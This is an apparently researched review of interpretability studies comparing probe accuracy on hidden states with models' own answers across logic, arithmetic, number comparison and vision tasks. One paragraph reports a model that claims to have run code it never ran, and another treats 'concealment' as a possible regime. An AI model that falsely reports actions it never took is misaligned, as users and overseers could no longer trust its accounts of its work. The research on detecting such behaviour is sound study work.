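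Holding out whole structures keeps the probe from relying on a familiar proof pattern, but its wording might still distinguish a foil from a valid conclusion. Word overlap between conclusion and premises gave an AUROC of only 0.76, and a separate text-encoding model gave 0.64. On 73 foils with essentially the same words as the valid conclusion, the probe still scored 0.90.

A foil might also sound implausible even without the premises. To test for this, Villuri and colleagues trained probes on runs without the premises, which scored 0.82, and on runs with another problem's premises, which scored 0.83. With the right premises, the score was 0.96. By Garg's measure, with 0.83 as the baseline, the probe closed 78% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. This share varied by type of foil. Without premises, the score was 0.93 for negations but only 0.59 for foils that swapped who did what to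 whom. The right premises raised the score for swapped foils to 0.92. That increase is the best evidence that the model checked the conclusion against the premises, although the rules produced only 46 foils of this type.

### How an offset erases the verdict

Most of the information about validity was still present at the last step, where the logit margin had an AUROC of 0.887 with no training. But all 1,200 margins were positive, so the answer was always YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so if the margins followed a bell curve, only about two in a million would be negative.

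The fitted threshold described below was 2.93. If that is also the average margin, one standard deviation is about 0.63, and the paper's figures give a margin of roughly 3.3 for a typical valid conclusion and 2.5 for a typical foil. Both are above zero, so the model answers YES to both. Subtracting 2.93 leaves +0.4 and −0.4, so the answer is YES for the valid conclusion and NO for the foil.

Villuri and colleagues tested this threshold, like the probe, only on structures not used to fit it. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the threshold gave the same accuracy and requires no labeled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

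An AUROC of 0.887 may seem high for an accuracy of 81%. Suppose the margins for valid conclusions and for foils form two bell curves of equal width, with averages d′ standard deviations apart (here measured within each group). Then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2) and best accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The measured d′ was 1.72, which gives an AUROC of 0.89 and a best accuracy of 0.81, almost exactly what the experiment found. One threshold therefore recovered about all that the margin had to offer. Along the probe's direction d′ was 2.28, so the model's readout also missed some information that the probe found. That loss, 0.076 in AUROC, was much smaller than the loss at the threshold.

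### Worked examples, model size and wording

Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy about as much as the fitted threshold did. On the same 1,120 problems, accuracy rose to 81.9%, and the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. The rank correlation between old and new margins was 0.79, so the examples did more than shift every margin by the same amount. But the reordering hardly improved the ranking, with the margin's AUROC rising only from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, so the written steps probably added new computation.

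Larger Qwen3 models had little or no offset, but the 8B model ran into a different problem.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Only YES or NO allowed, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when it could write freely because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. The probe scored slightly higher than the margin even in the larger models. The probe corrected 52 of the 4B model's 82 errors, but the overall scores imply it also got about 30 problems wrong that the model had right.

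Training a model to follow instructions didn't create the offset. The 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before that training, and the 4B model had almost none.

Accuracy depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. Villuri and colleagues tried 24 prompts on each of five models, varying the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, larger offsets went with lower accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because accuracy on a balanced test has to be 50% once an offset pushes every margin to one side of zero. The stronger evidence is that the margin's AUROC varied two to eight times less across prompts than accuracy did. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) likewise attributes a bias toward one answer to the prompt.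 A threshold fitted to one phrasing also gave only 63–75% accuracy on another if their offsets differed by two standard deviations.

Arbitrary labels caused a failure that changing the decision threshold can't fix. When "B" meant that the premises supported the conclusion and "A" meant that they didn't, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one of the option orders, which means it ranked the problems almost perfectly in reverse.

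### Three regimes and a maze

Villuri and colleagues propose comparing the probe's AUROC with the margin's whenever a model's answers are no better than chance.

| Regime | Probe | Margin | Predicted remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | a new threshold |
| Misalignment, or concealment | high | about 0.5 | access to the hidden states |
| Absence | low | low | none |

Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers mostly show miscalibration, with a little misalignment. The scheme has no fixed cutoffs, and the backwards margin fits none of the three rows. "Absence" means only that a linear probe finds nothing, and the model might still solve the problem if it could reason in writing.

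To check that the method doesn't find hidden verdicts everywhere, Villuri and colleagues built a maze task. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model must judge a claim about where the ant ends up. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the claim alone doesn't reveal whether it is true. A probe given only the claim scored 0.500.

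Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which is close to absence. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. Most of the weak signal the probe found on these shorter paths was missing from the margin, so this result looks more like misalignment than the logic results do. The 1.7B model was closer to miscalibration. Its answers were only 52.5% accurate, but its margin had an AUROC of 0.80, and fitting a threshold raised accuracy to 70.9%.

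### When the answer text gives the verdict away

The one-word format matters because the text of a longer answer can indicate its quality. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusion themselves and trained probes to predict whether it was correct. Their baseline used ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete.

When answers were labeled correct by keyword matching, the text features scored 0.870 on new problems and the probe 0.856. Two stronger language models then graded the answers properly, which cut the share counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these grades, the text features scored 0.947 on the 4B model's answers and the probe 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which can be detected without the hidden states. Keyword labels also favor the probe because they depend partly on the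 wording, which the hidden states encode. Before the model had written anything, four measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises, predicted success better than any probe.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their logic results support this for yes-or-no verdicts, but not for the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found on factual questions. That gap depends only on how the candidate answers rank, so a bad threshold can't explain it.

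### Cause and effect

*Causal Tongue-Tie* reports an even larger gap on questions about causes. Its main test uses 80 questions in which the prompt contradicts common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. Across nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes were right 97–100% of the time, compared with 35–53% for the models' Yes or No answers.

The paper doesn't report the margin's AUROC, which would identify the regime, and the other evidence is mixed. Two models answered Yes to every question and a third to 95% of them, as a large offset would produce. But Qwen2.5-7B answered Yes to 70%, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is Yes and on those whose correct answer is No) was only 0.51. If its margin had ranked these questions as well as Qwen3-0.6B's ranked the logic problems, the same bell-curve model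 would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.74 at that Yes rate. An offset alone doesn't explain this model's errors, and misalignment fits better.

A calibration test on the same model suggests the opposite. A cutoff of about −6 on its Yes/No scores separated the calibration questions perfectly. Perfect separation around the wrong cutoff is what miscalibration looks like, though *Causal Tongue-Tie* treats the result as an artifact of the fit. The new cutoff produced more Yes answers on the test questions, but Yes was correct for all of them, so this doesn't show whether the model would still have answered No where it should.

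The answer format had a large effect. Qwen2.5-7B was right every time when it chose between options A and B, which stated the two causal directions. The correct option was always A, so a preference for that letter could have helped. That preference can't be the whole explanation, because the model was right less than 40% of the time under another A/B wording in which A was also always correct.

There is also reason to doubt the probe. The paper pairs each question with a reversed version, which asks whether the effect causes the cause, and acknowledges that the probe's labels partly coincide with the form of the question, so a probe could score well by detecting which version it was reading. The probe's accuracy and the models' accuracy also seem to cover different prompts. The paper reports a probe score of 0.994 for several models, which is 159 out of 160 and can't come from 80 questions.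 In controlled tests that separated direct causes from common causes and mere correlation, the probe was right every time, but so were the answers of Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B, which left no gap for these two models. When the researchers held out two related kinds of question from the probe's training, the probe scored 0.083 on one of them, while the model's answers were all correct.

Copying the final-layer state from a question that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly fixed 24 of 42 wrong answers, compared with 13 for a random state. Only the readout comes after that layer, so the copy replaces the model's answer with its answer to the other question. This fixes an error whenever the two questions have the same correct answer, so the result doesn't show that the model can use the information.

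The paper's public release includes the Yes and No probabilities for each question, so anyone could compute the missing AUROC. That would show which regime these questions fall into, but not whether the probe detects causal direction.

### Unsolvable mathematics problems

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) studies models that give confident answers to mathematics problems with no solution. The test set has 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction. One unsolvable version asks about license plates with two different letters and then requires the two letters to be the same, but Llama 3.1 8B still calculated a number.

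Like Park and colleagues, they trained two probes on each of seven models. The *knowledge* probe predicts whether the problem is solvable, and the *verbalization* probe predicts whether the model treats it as solvable. On the license plate problem, the knowledge probe predicted that the problem was unsolvable, while the verbalization probe predicted that the model would treat it as solvable. Across models, AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.87 for the knowledge probe and from 0.83 to 0.94 for the verbalization probe. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, where 1 means identical directions and two random directions would score near 0.

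Separate directions don't establish misalignment, because probes trained to predict different labels will usually have different weights, even if the model uses solvability well when it answers. Xiros and colleagues also give no baseline from the problem text, so the knowledge probe may partly detect signs of editing.

They found that prompts mainly change verbalization. When the prompt warned Gemma-4-31B that a problem might be unsolvable, only the verbalization probe's prediction changed in 34.6% of cases, and only the knowledge probe's changed in 6.6%. This difference comes partly from how the probes were trained. Both learned from responses to several prompts. Changing the prompt often changes the model's response but never changes whether the problem is solvable, so the knowledge probe learned to ignore the prompt.

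The models' behavior under these prompts is better evidence about the regime. Stronger warnings made every model decline many more unsolvable problems but only a few more solvable ones. A model whose decisions contained no information about solvability would have declined many more of both. This fits miscalibration if the warnings lowered the threshold for declining, but they might also have made the models check more carefully for contradictions.

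Steering hidden states toward "unsolvable" at high strength made Qwen3-4B decline 60–80% of solvable problems, up from about 1%. Steering only where the knowledge probe indicated "unsolvable" avoided most of these errors, but then the probe was supplying the verdict. In Gemma and Llama, steering moved the hidden states as intended but had no measurable effect on how often the models declined. The answers here are long solutions, so they have no single YES-minus-NO margin to test. A comparable test could score "unsolvable" against a numerical answer at the point where the model commits to one.

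### Readouts that are still learning

A model also has to learn its readout, which can lag behind the hidden states early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined this in Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from throughout training. One task was to choose the verb after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", which takes "are", not "is".

At step 512 of 143,000, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's hidden states distinguished singular from plural subjects with 93% accuracy, while the model's own readout chose the right verb 50% of the time. He et al. then kept the hidden states fixed and tried readouts from other points in training. The best readout from the intermediate snapshots scored 49%. By step 2,000, the model's own readout was right every time.

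This looks like misalignment, but the score can't rule out miscalibration. It measures how often the correct verb gets the higher logit, which amounts to thresholding the difference between the two logits at zero. With singular and plural subjects equally common, a readout that always favored "is" would score 50%, no matter how well that difference ranked the sentences. Each of the other readouts could have its own offset. The AUROC of the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is" would distinguish the two explanations.

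A constant offset can't explain every early failure. On phrases such as "The author that admires the senators", Pythia-1B's readout gave the right verb only 22% of the time at step 512, while the probe was almost always right. On a balanced test, an offset alone can't lower accuracy that far below 50%, so the margin must also have tended to rank the sentences backwards.

Swapping in the final readout did help slightly later, at step 1,000, where it raised verb accuracy on Pythia-1B's hidden states from 80.0% to 92.5%. When He and colleagues first rotated the final readout to match the earlier one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The gain therefore depended on the final readout's orientation. But a rotation changes both the direction of the margin and its offset, so this result doesn't show which of the two mattered either.

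He and colleagues also trained four 31-million-parameter models from scratch, three of which differed only in how fast the readout learned. Here the probe and the model predicted how common the next word would be. The faster the readout learned, the smaller the early gap. The gap closed by step 1,024 in every model except the one with the slowest readout, where it took until step 2,048. This is direct evidence that a lagging readout can contribute to such a gap, although changing the readout's learning rate also changed the hidden states.

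Some gaps between probe and model accuracy in the Pythia models lasted through training. In the final version of Pythia-6.9B, the probe was still almost perfect on phrases like the one about the senators, while the model chose the right verb 75% of the time. When asked which of two numbers was greater, the model was right 63% of the time, and the probe again scored nearly 100%. But a probe on the untrained network already scored 86% on those numbers, so the probe may have learned a value for each number and done the comparison itself.

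## Number size: comparisons the model encodes but answers wrongly

Comparing two numbers is harder for a model when only one is in scientific notation. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580?" (580 is larger, because 5.7 × 10^2 is 570.) The models answered correctly 50–70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Linear probes on their hidden states picked the larger number 93.5–98.9% of the time. The table shows both accuracies, in percent, on 1,600 held-out questions.

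| Model | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 94.2% of the questions correctly, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini answered 92.1% correctly. Nobody outside OpenAI can probe these two models because their weights are secret.

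### Probes for size, ratio and order

Yuchi and colleagues trained three kinds of linear probe. The *size* probe takes the hidden state at the last token of a number and predicts the base-2 logarithm of the number's value, which is 9.155 for 570 and 9.180 for 580. On Mistral-7B its median error was 2.3% of the number. Since 570 and 580 differ by less than 2%, an error that large can easily reverse their order. In all seven models, comparing the two predicted sizes was no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15% of each other.

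The other two probes read the last token of the question, just before the answer. The *ratio* probe predicts log₂(a/b), which is −0.025 for this pair. It compared numbers more accurately than the size probe in every model. The accuracy in the table is for the *order* probe, which predicts only which number is larger.

Yuchi and colleagues conclude that the models compare the numbers internally. But, as with Pythia's number comparisons, the probe may be making the comparison itself by subtracting one logarithm from the other. Better evidence comes from four models in which the order probe was much more accurate on close pairs than the size and ratio probes, as one would expect if those models had already compared the numbers. However, the order probe has an advantage on close pairs anyway, because its training concentrates on the boundary between the two answers, while a ratio probe has to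 fit the whole range.

The size probe's R² on the mixed-notation questions was above 0.998, but the numbers had two to nine digits, with each length equally common. If the values were spread evenly within each length, the digit count alone would give an R² of about 0.99. The median error of 2.3% is more impressive, because knowing only the digit count would not give an error that small.

A size probe trained on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation (R² of 0.56), and one trained on scientific notation did worse still on decimals (0.34). According to Yuchi and colleagues, many directions fit a single notation, and training on one notation doesn't favor a direction that works for both. A probe trained on both notations finds such a direction, but that doesn't show that the model uses it. On numbers from scientific papers, the median error rose to 19% and R² fell to 0.51. *Language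 Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limit with a different kind of probe, which did poorly on natural text when trained on artificial arithmetic prompts but did well on both when trained on natural text.

### Why the answers are wrong

When both numbers were in the same notation, the models answered correctly every time. They could therefore follow the question and name a number, and failed only when the notations were mixed.

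Some of the errors come from a bias toward one position. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, regardless of the values. The prompt contained one worked example, and when Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in it, Llama-2 always chose the number in the other position. (They write that the example's correct answer originally came second, but in the prompt they print it comes first.) This bias acts like the threshold offset in the logic problems, so the models' scores could rank the questions well even when their answers are wrong. Yuchi and colleagues don't report how well the scores for the two answers rank the questions. A single logit margin wouldn't always be enough to measure this, because the answers can be several tokens long, and 5.7 × 10^2 and 580 both start with 5.

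The probes read hidden states from a prompt without the worked example, so the probe result and the answer in each row of the table come from different runs. The worked example skewed some of the answers but couldn't affect the probe results.

Adding more examples, with the correct answer alternating between first and second place, improved every model. With five examples, Llama-2, Mistral and OLMo-2 lost their preference for one position. But position bias can't explain all of the errors, because all seven open models stayed close to chance on numbers within about 7% of each other. The two GPT models got 75–85% of those comparisons right.

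Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the comparison also forms too late. The size of each number becomes decodable only after several layers, and the order of the numbers later still, which leaves few layers to turn that order into an answer. In support, they found that a model's average probe score over the first three layers, though low, correlated strongly with its accuracy.

In the table, the first five models rank in the same order by probe accuracy as by answer accuracy, even though these probe scores come from much later layers. Only Llama-2 and Mistral, whose answers did not depend on the numbers, break the pattern. Better models may simply have better probe scores at every depth, and with seven models it is hard to tell whether the early layers matter in particular.

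### Adding the probe's loss to fine-tuning

To test whether better hidden states cause better answers, Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 8,000 comparisons. They minimized

L = L_answer + βL_probe

where L_answer penalizes wrong written answers and L_probe penalizes the errors of an order probe placed nine-tenths of the way through the layers. The second term pushes the model to make the order easier to decode at that layer, which also changes the layers before it.

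Ordinary fine-tuning, with β = 0, raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, removing 80% of the errors. With β = 0.02, accuracy reached 94.8%, removing 38% of the remaining errors. The extra gain was uneven. Mistral went from 95.7% to 99.3%, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B went from 84.1% to 95.2%. DeepSeek's improvement alone was about half of the net gain across all seven models. Llama-2 got two more questions right out of 1,600, and Llama-3.1 got ten more wrong. The paper gives one learning rate, chosen in the same search as β, so it may not be the best rate for ordinary fine-tuning.

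Adding L_probe improved the answers of most models, and Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better knowledge causally leads to better answers. But the probe's label, which number is larger, is also the correct answer, so L_probe is effectively a second training signal for the same task. Adding a loss for the size probe, which targets the representation of the numbers themselves, brought no improvement. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that size was already encoded too accurately to benefit. The experiment also doesn't explain the original errors, because the order of the numbers was already decodable before fine-tuning.

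### Bringing out a skill or teaching it

The 80% reduction from ordinary fine-tuning has two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have connected a comparison the model already made to its answer, or the 8,000 labeled examples may have taught it to compare across notations. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that final accuracy can't distinguish the two, since both raise it. They propose to measure how much the model had to learn along the way:

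EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L_final)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example i just before it learns from that example, and L_final is the finished model's average loss on new examples. For example, the loss on a comparison might start at 1 bit, the loss from random guessing, and end at 0.2 bits. If the loss drops after ten examples, EDL is about 8 bits, which suggests that training brought out an existing skill. If it falls steadily over 8,000 examples, EDL is about 3,200 bits, which suggests that training taught the model a new skill.

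*Bits That Count* applies this measure to arithmetic and other tasks and reports that bringing out a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, sometimes only a single example. The number of parameters that have to change can also help show whether training brought out a skill or taught it. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Yuchi and colleagues' settings give about 7 million trainable parameters for Llama-3.1-8B, enough that their training could have taught the skill.

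This kind of test is more convincing with a control. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which on rare prompts claims to have run code that it never ran. They trained it on examples of this behavior, updating only 5% of the parameters in a small add-on to the model. It reached 64% of the score it got when they updated the whole add-on. For the control, they used two behaviors that an extensive search had never found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, and the figure was 0%. The result depends on how many parameters are updated, since the model learned nothing when they updated too few and the difference disappeared when they updated all of them.

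Kane and colleagues tested behavioral tendencies, but the same design could work for number comparison. Researchers could train a small share of the parameters on mixed-notation questions and, as a control, on a similar task whose answer no probe can decode. Until someone runs this experiment, the best clue is that five worked examples in the prompt improved every model, so some of the skill was probably there already. Accuracy on close pairs stayed near chance, so the models may have needed training to compare those.

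### Does the model use the sizes it encodes?

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) changed hidden states while models answered questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Yuchi and colleagues didn't do this on their related task. As with mixed notation, models did worst on quantities close in size.

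Sasaki and colleagues first tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base favored one answer over the other. They measured this preference using each answer's average log-probability per token, which works even when both answers start with the same digit. On close pairs of metric lengths, the true difference in size explained 2% of the variation in the model's preference. Two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. These cues favor opposite answers for pairs such as 110 cm and 1.2 m.

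They then searched the hidden states for groups of directions that encoded particular quantities, and swapped those parts of the hidden states between questions. Swapping the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units changed the answers as predicted more often than swapping the two lengths on a common scale. The common-scale swaps still worked better than chance, so the hidden states encoded these lengths to some extent, but the answers depended more on the numeral and unit differences.

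If models treat scientific notation in the same way, a size probe could be accurate even though the model bases its answer mostly on cues such as the leading digits and the exponent. That would also help explain the failures on close pairs. However, *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B do use linearly encoded birth years, death years and latitudes in numerical reasoning tasks.

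### Arithmetic errors

In arithmetic, some wrong answers seem to start with a poor representation of a number. Earlier probes suggested that models represent all numbers imprecisely. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), a linear probe's predictions correlated highly with the true values, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1% of them. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) showed that much of this imprecision came from the probe.

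Kadlčík and colleagues studied models that have a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999. They probed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. Parts of these embeddings rise and fall in waves as the integers increase, so they built a probe that matches an embedding against a pattern of sines and cosines for each integer. In most models, the probe identified integers it hadn't seen in training almost perfectly, and its accuracy was zero when they shuffled the embeddings. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, where the probe did poorly even though the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. A low score from this probe therefore doesn't mean a model is bad at arithmetic.

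The share of arithmetic errors that involved a number the probe misread ranged from 0% to 41%, depending on the model and the operation. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The model got 17.6% of additions involving these numbers wrong, compared with 2.6% of additions overall. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the four embeddings to fit the wave pattern, the 17.6% error rate fell to 13.0%. This small causal test suggests that imprecise embeddings caused some of the errors.

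Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found a different kind of error, in which the correct result was decodable but the model didn't give it. They had Gemma 2 2B add pairs of three-digit numbers and probed its hidden state at the equals sign. Almost every error affected the hundreds digit, so they trained one probe to predict the hundreds digit the model would write and another to predict the correct one. In late layers, both probes were more than 90% accurate on a set where half of the model's answers were wrong, so the second probe must have predicted the correct digit for at least 80% of the wrong answers.

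The result also depended on the type of probe. A linear regression, which has to place the digits in order along a line, failed, but a probe that reads the digit from an angle on a circle succeeded. So did an ordinary linear classifier, which computes a separate weighted sum for each digit.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the probe was adding the numbers itself. The digits of both inputs were decodable at layer 5, but the correct sum became decodable only much later, which is evidence against the probe doing the addition. They conclude that the probe probably refines partial, noisy information about the result. If the errors follow a pattern, such as a hundreds digit that is one too high, the probe might also infer the correct digit from the digit the model is about to write and signs that this digit is wrong.

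Probes trained to detect errors were about 95% accurate on the balanced set, but the model gets only about 1% of these sums wrong. At that rate, if a detector missed 5% of errors and flagged 5% of correct sums, only about one in six flagged sums would be wrong. When asked to redo flagged steps in word problems, the model corrected at most 11.8% of the real errors. So even when the correct digit was decodable, the model usually failed to produce it on a second try.

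Štefánik and colleagues probed each layer of Llama 3.2 3B for the correct result when the model answered arithmetic problems wrongly. They could decode it from at least one layer in 57% of subtraction errors, 26% of multiplication errors and 94% of division errors, though checking many layers makes a lucky match more likely. Steering the hidden states toward the correct number fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors across three models, but the researchers supplied that number.

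Removing layers gives better evidence because it doesn't give the model the answer. For each operation, Štefánik and colleagues identified the three layers after which a correct result most often stopped being decodable, and removed them one at a time. Removing any of the three layers for division cut errors by 27–64%. For multiplication, only one of the three removals helped, cutting errors by 26%.

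## Images and long documents: evidence encoded but not used

A vision-language model answers questions about images by turning each image into extra tokens for a language model. A vision encoder, which is a network trained on images, divides the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. A projection layer then converts these lists into the format of the language model's hidden states, and the language model processes them along with the question's tokens.

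Researchers can train probes on the encoder's output, on the projected features, at the image positions in any layer of the language model, and at the position where the answer begins. If a property is decodable at one of these stages but not at the next, the failure probably lies between them. In most current models the image comes before the question, and each position can attend only to earlier ones. The hidden states at the image positions therefore don't depend on the question, and attention has to bring the relevant part of the image to the answer position. A *routing failure* occurs when the evidence is in the hidden states but doesn't reach the point where it could determine the answer.

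### Overlapping circles

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested models on BlindTest, seven simple visual tasks such as judging whether two circles overlap and counting how often two lines cross. Four leading commercial models of the time averaged 58%. The researchers then trained linear probes on the image features of two small open models, before and after the projection layer. The table shows accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 50% for circles and 33% for lines.

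| Model | Task | Probe before projection | Probe after projection | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-vision | circles | 99.8 | 99.7 | 73.2 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | lines | 99.5 | 99.6 | 33.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | circles | 100 | 100 | 83.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | lines | 100 | 100 | 37.8 |

The language models therefore received enough information to solve both tasks, but they may never have computed whether the circles overlapped. As with the number comparisons, the probe may have learned to compute this itself from its 8,880 labeled training images of circles. A probe trained only on circles that were far apart or overlapped a lot did poorly when the circles nearly touched.

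Another comparison points more directly to the language model. The 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision uses the same vision encoder as the small version but was much better at naming a circled letter in a word when the letters had extra space between them.

### Sorting errors by cause

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how many of a model's errors occur even though its hidden states contain the evidence for the right answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about the color, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs.

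Their probe, VELens, uses the language model's own readout. In every layer, it applies the readout to the hidden state at each image patch, which ranks all the words in the vocabulary. If the traffic light in a photograph is red, a patch's score is the share of competing color words that rank below "red":

s = (competing words ranked below the target) / (all competing words)

If "red" ranks above nine of ten other colors, the patch scores 0.9. VELens averages the scores over the patches that cover the object to get one number per layer, and a logistic regression uses these numbers to predict whether the color is present. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. The best combination of the two had an AUROC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen. On Qwen, an ordinary linear probe detected the attributes almost as well as VELens, but it needs labeled examples of every color,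 while VELens can handle colors missing from its training data.

The probes found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for mistakes by the probes, Veikherman and colleagues derived a lower bound on the true share. Let μ be the share of errors in which the evidence is encoded and p the share in which the probe finds it. Let c be the chance that the probe finds nothing when there is nothing to find. The errors in which the probe finds nothing include a share c of those without evidence, and perhaps some others where it missed the evidence. So

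1 − p ≥ c(1 − μ)

Nobody can measure c directly, because nobody knows which errors lack evidence. Veikherman and colleagues instead added noise to the objects in the images the models had got wrong, and measured how often the probe then found nothing. They assume that this rate, q, is no higher than c, because moderate noise weakens the evidence without removing all of it. Putting q in place of c and rearranging gives

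μ ≥ 1 − (1 − p)/q

For LLaVA, the published figures imply that q is about 0.693, so μ is at least 1 − 0.156/0.693, or 77.5%. For Qwen, q is about 0.769, so μ is at least 1 − 0.300/0.769, or 61.0%. A similar argument, based on blurring everything except the object, gives an upper bound on μ, but for LLaVA that bound is 95% or higher, so it rules out few values.

The lower bound fails if the probe has a higher false-alarm rate on errors without evidence than on the noisy images. For example, it might predict "yellow" because the object is a banana, even if the image doesn't show the color clearly. But encoded evidence would still account for most errors unless the false-alarm rate on errors without evidence exceeded 69% for LLaVA or 40% for Qwen.

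VELens's definition of evidence is a bigger problem. If "green" ranks first at a patch and "red" second, the patch still scores 0.9 for red. When the model answers "green", VELens may count the patch as unused evidence for red, even though the hidden states supported "green" most strongly.

To test whether routing caused the errors, Veikherman and colleagues increased attention from the text to the object's patches in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the other errors, but it also made 4.7% of correct answers wrong. The difference between the two correction rates is consistent with a routing failure. However, about three-quarters of the errors with evidence remained even though the researchers had supplied the object's location, so either most of these errors have another cause or the intervention was inadequate.

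Genpei Zhang's *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) offers weaker evidence for the same explanation. Zhang blurred the part of each image that the question was about and selected 83 images where this hardly changed the output of Qwen3-VL-8B. Linear probes on the vision encoders of six models distinguished blurred from clear images with 72–79% accuracy, but the blur changed the models' top answer in only 2–11% of cases. Zhang calls this consistent with a routing failure. However, blurring often doesn't change the right answer, since a model should still identify a blurred bus as a bus. Selecting images where the blur had little effect on one model also makes small effects on the others more likely.

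### Comparing two images

Questions about two images make it easier to find where information is lost. Many models encode each image separately, so any comparison has to happen in the language model, where tokens from the second image can attend to the first. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhaoning Zhang, 2026) asked models which of four candidates marked in the second image matched a point or shape marked in the first. Some questions used exact copies of abstract squiggles, some used photographs of one scene from different viewpoints, and some asked for the same part on two objects, such as an ear on two cats.

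Zhang corrected each model's scores for the letters A to D using separate labeled questions, then compared the model's answers with a probe's. If this calibration closes the gap between them, the model had only the kind of offset that Villuri and colleagues found in logic answers. Calibration did close the gap for Qwen3-VL-2B on familiar shapes. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B in percent; guessing gives 25%.

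| Task | Own answer | Calibrated answer | Probe at the answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied squiggles | 41 | 43 | 64 |
| Same scene | 77.0 | 77.8 | 80.4 |
| Same part, different objects | 43.8 | 46.0 | 43.3 |

For the squiggles, a probe can decode the result of the comparison at the answer position, but the model does not seem to use it and often gives a different answer. Removing or amplifying the directions the probe uses changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Adding the readout's direction for a different letter at the same layer switched about 3–4% of answers to that letter, so the experiment could detect an effect, though it was not very sensitive.

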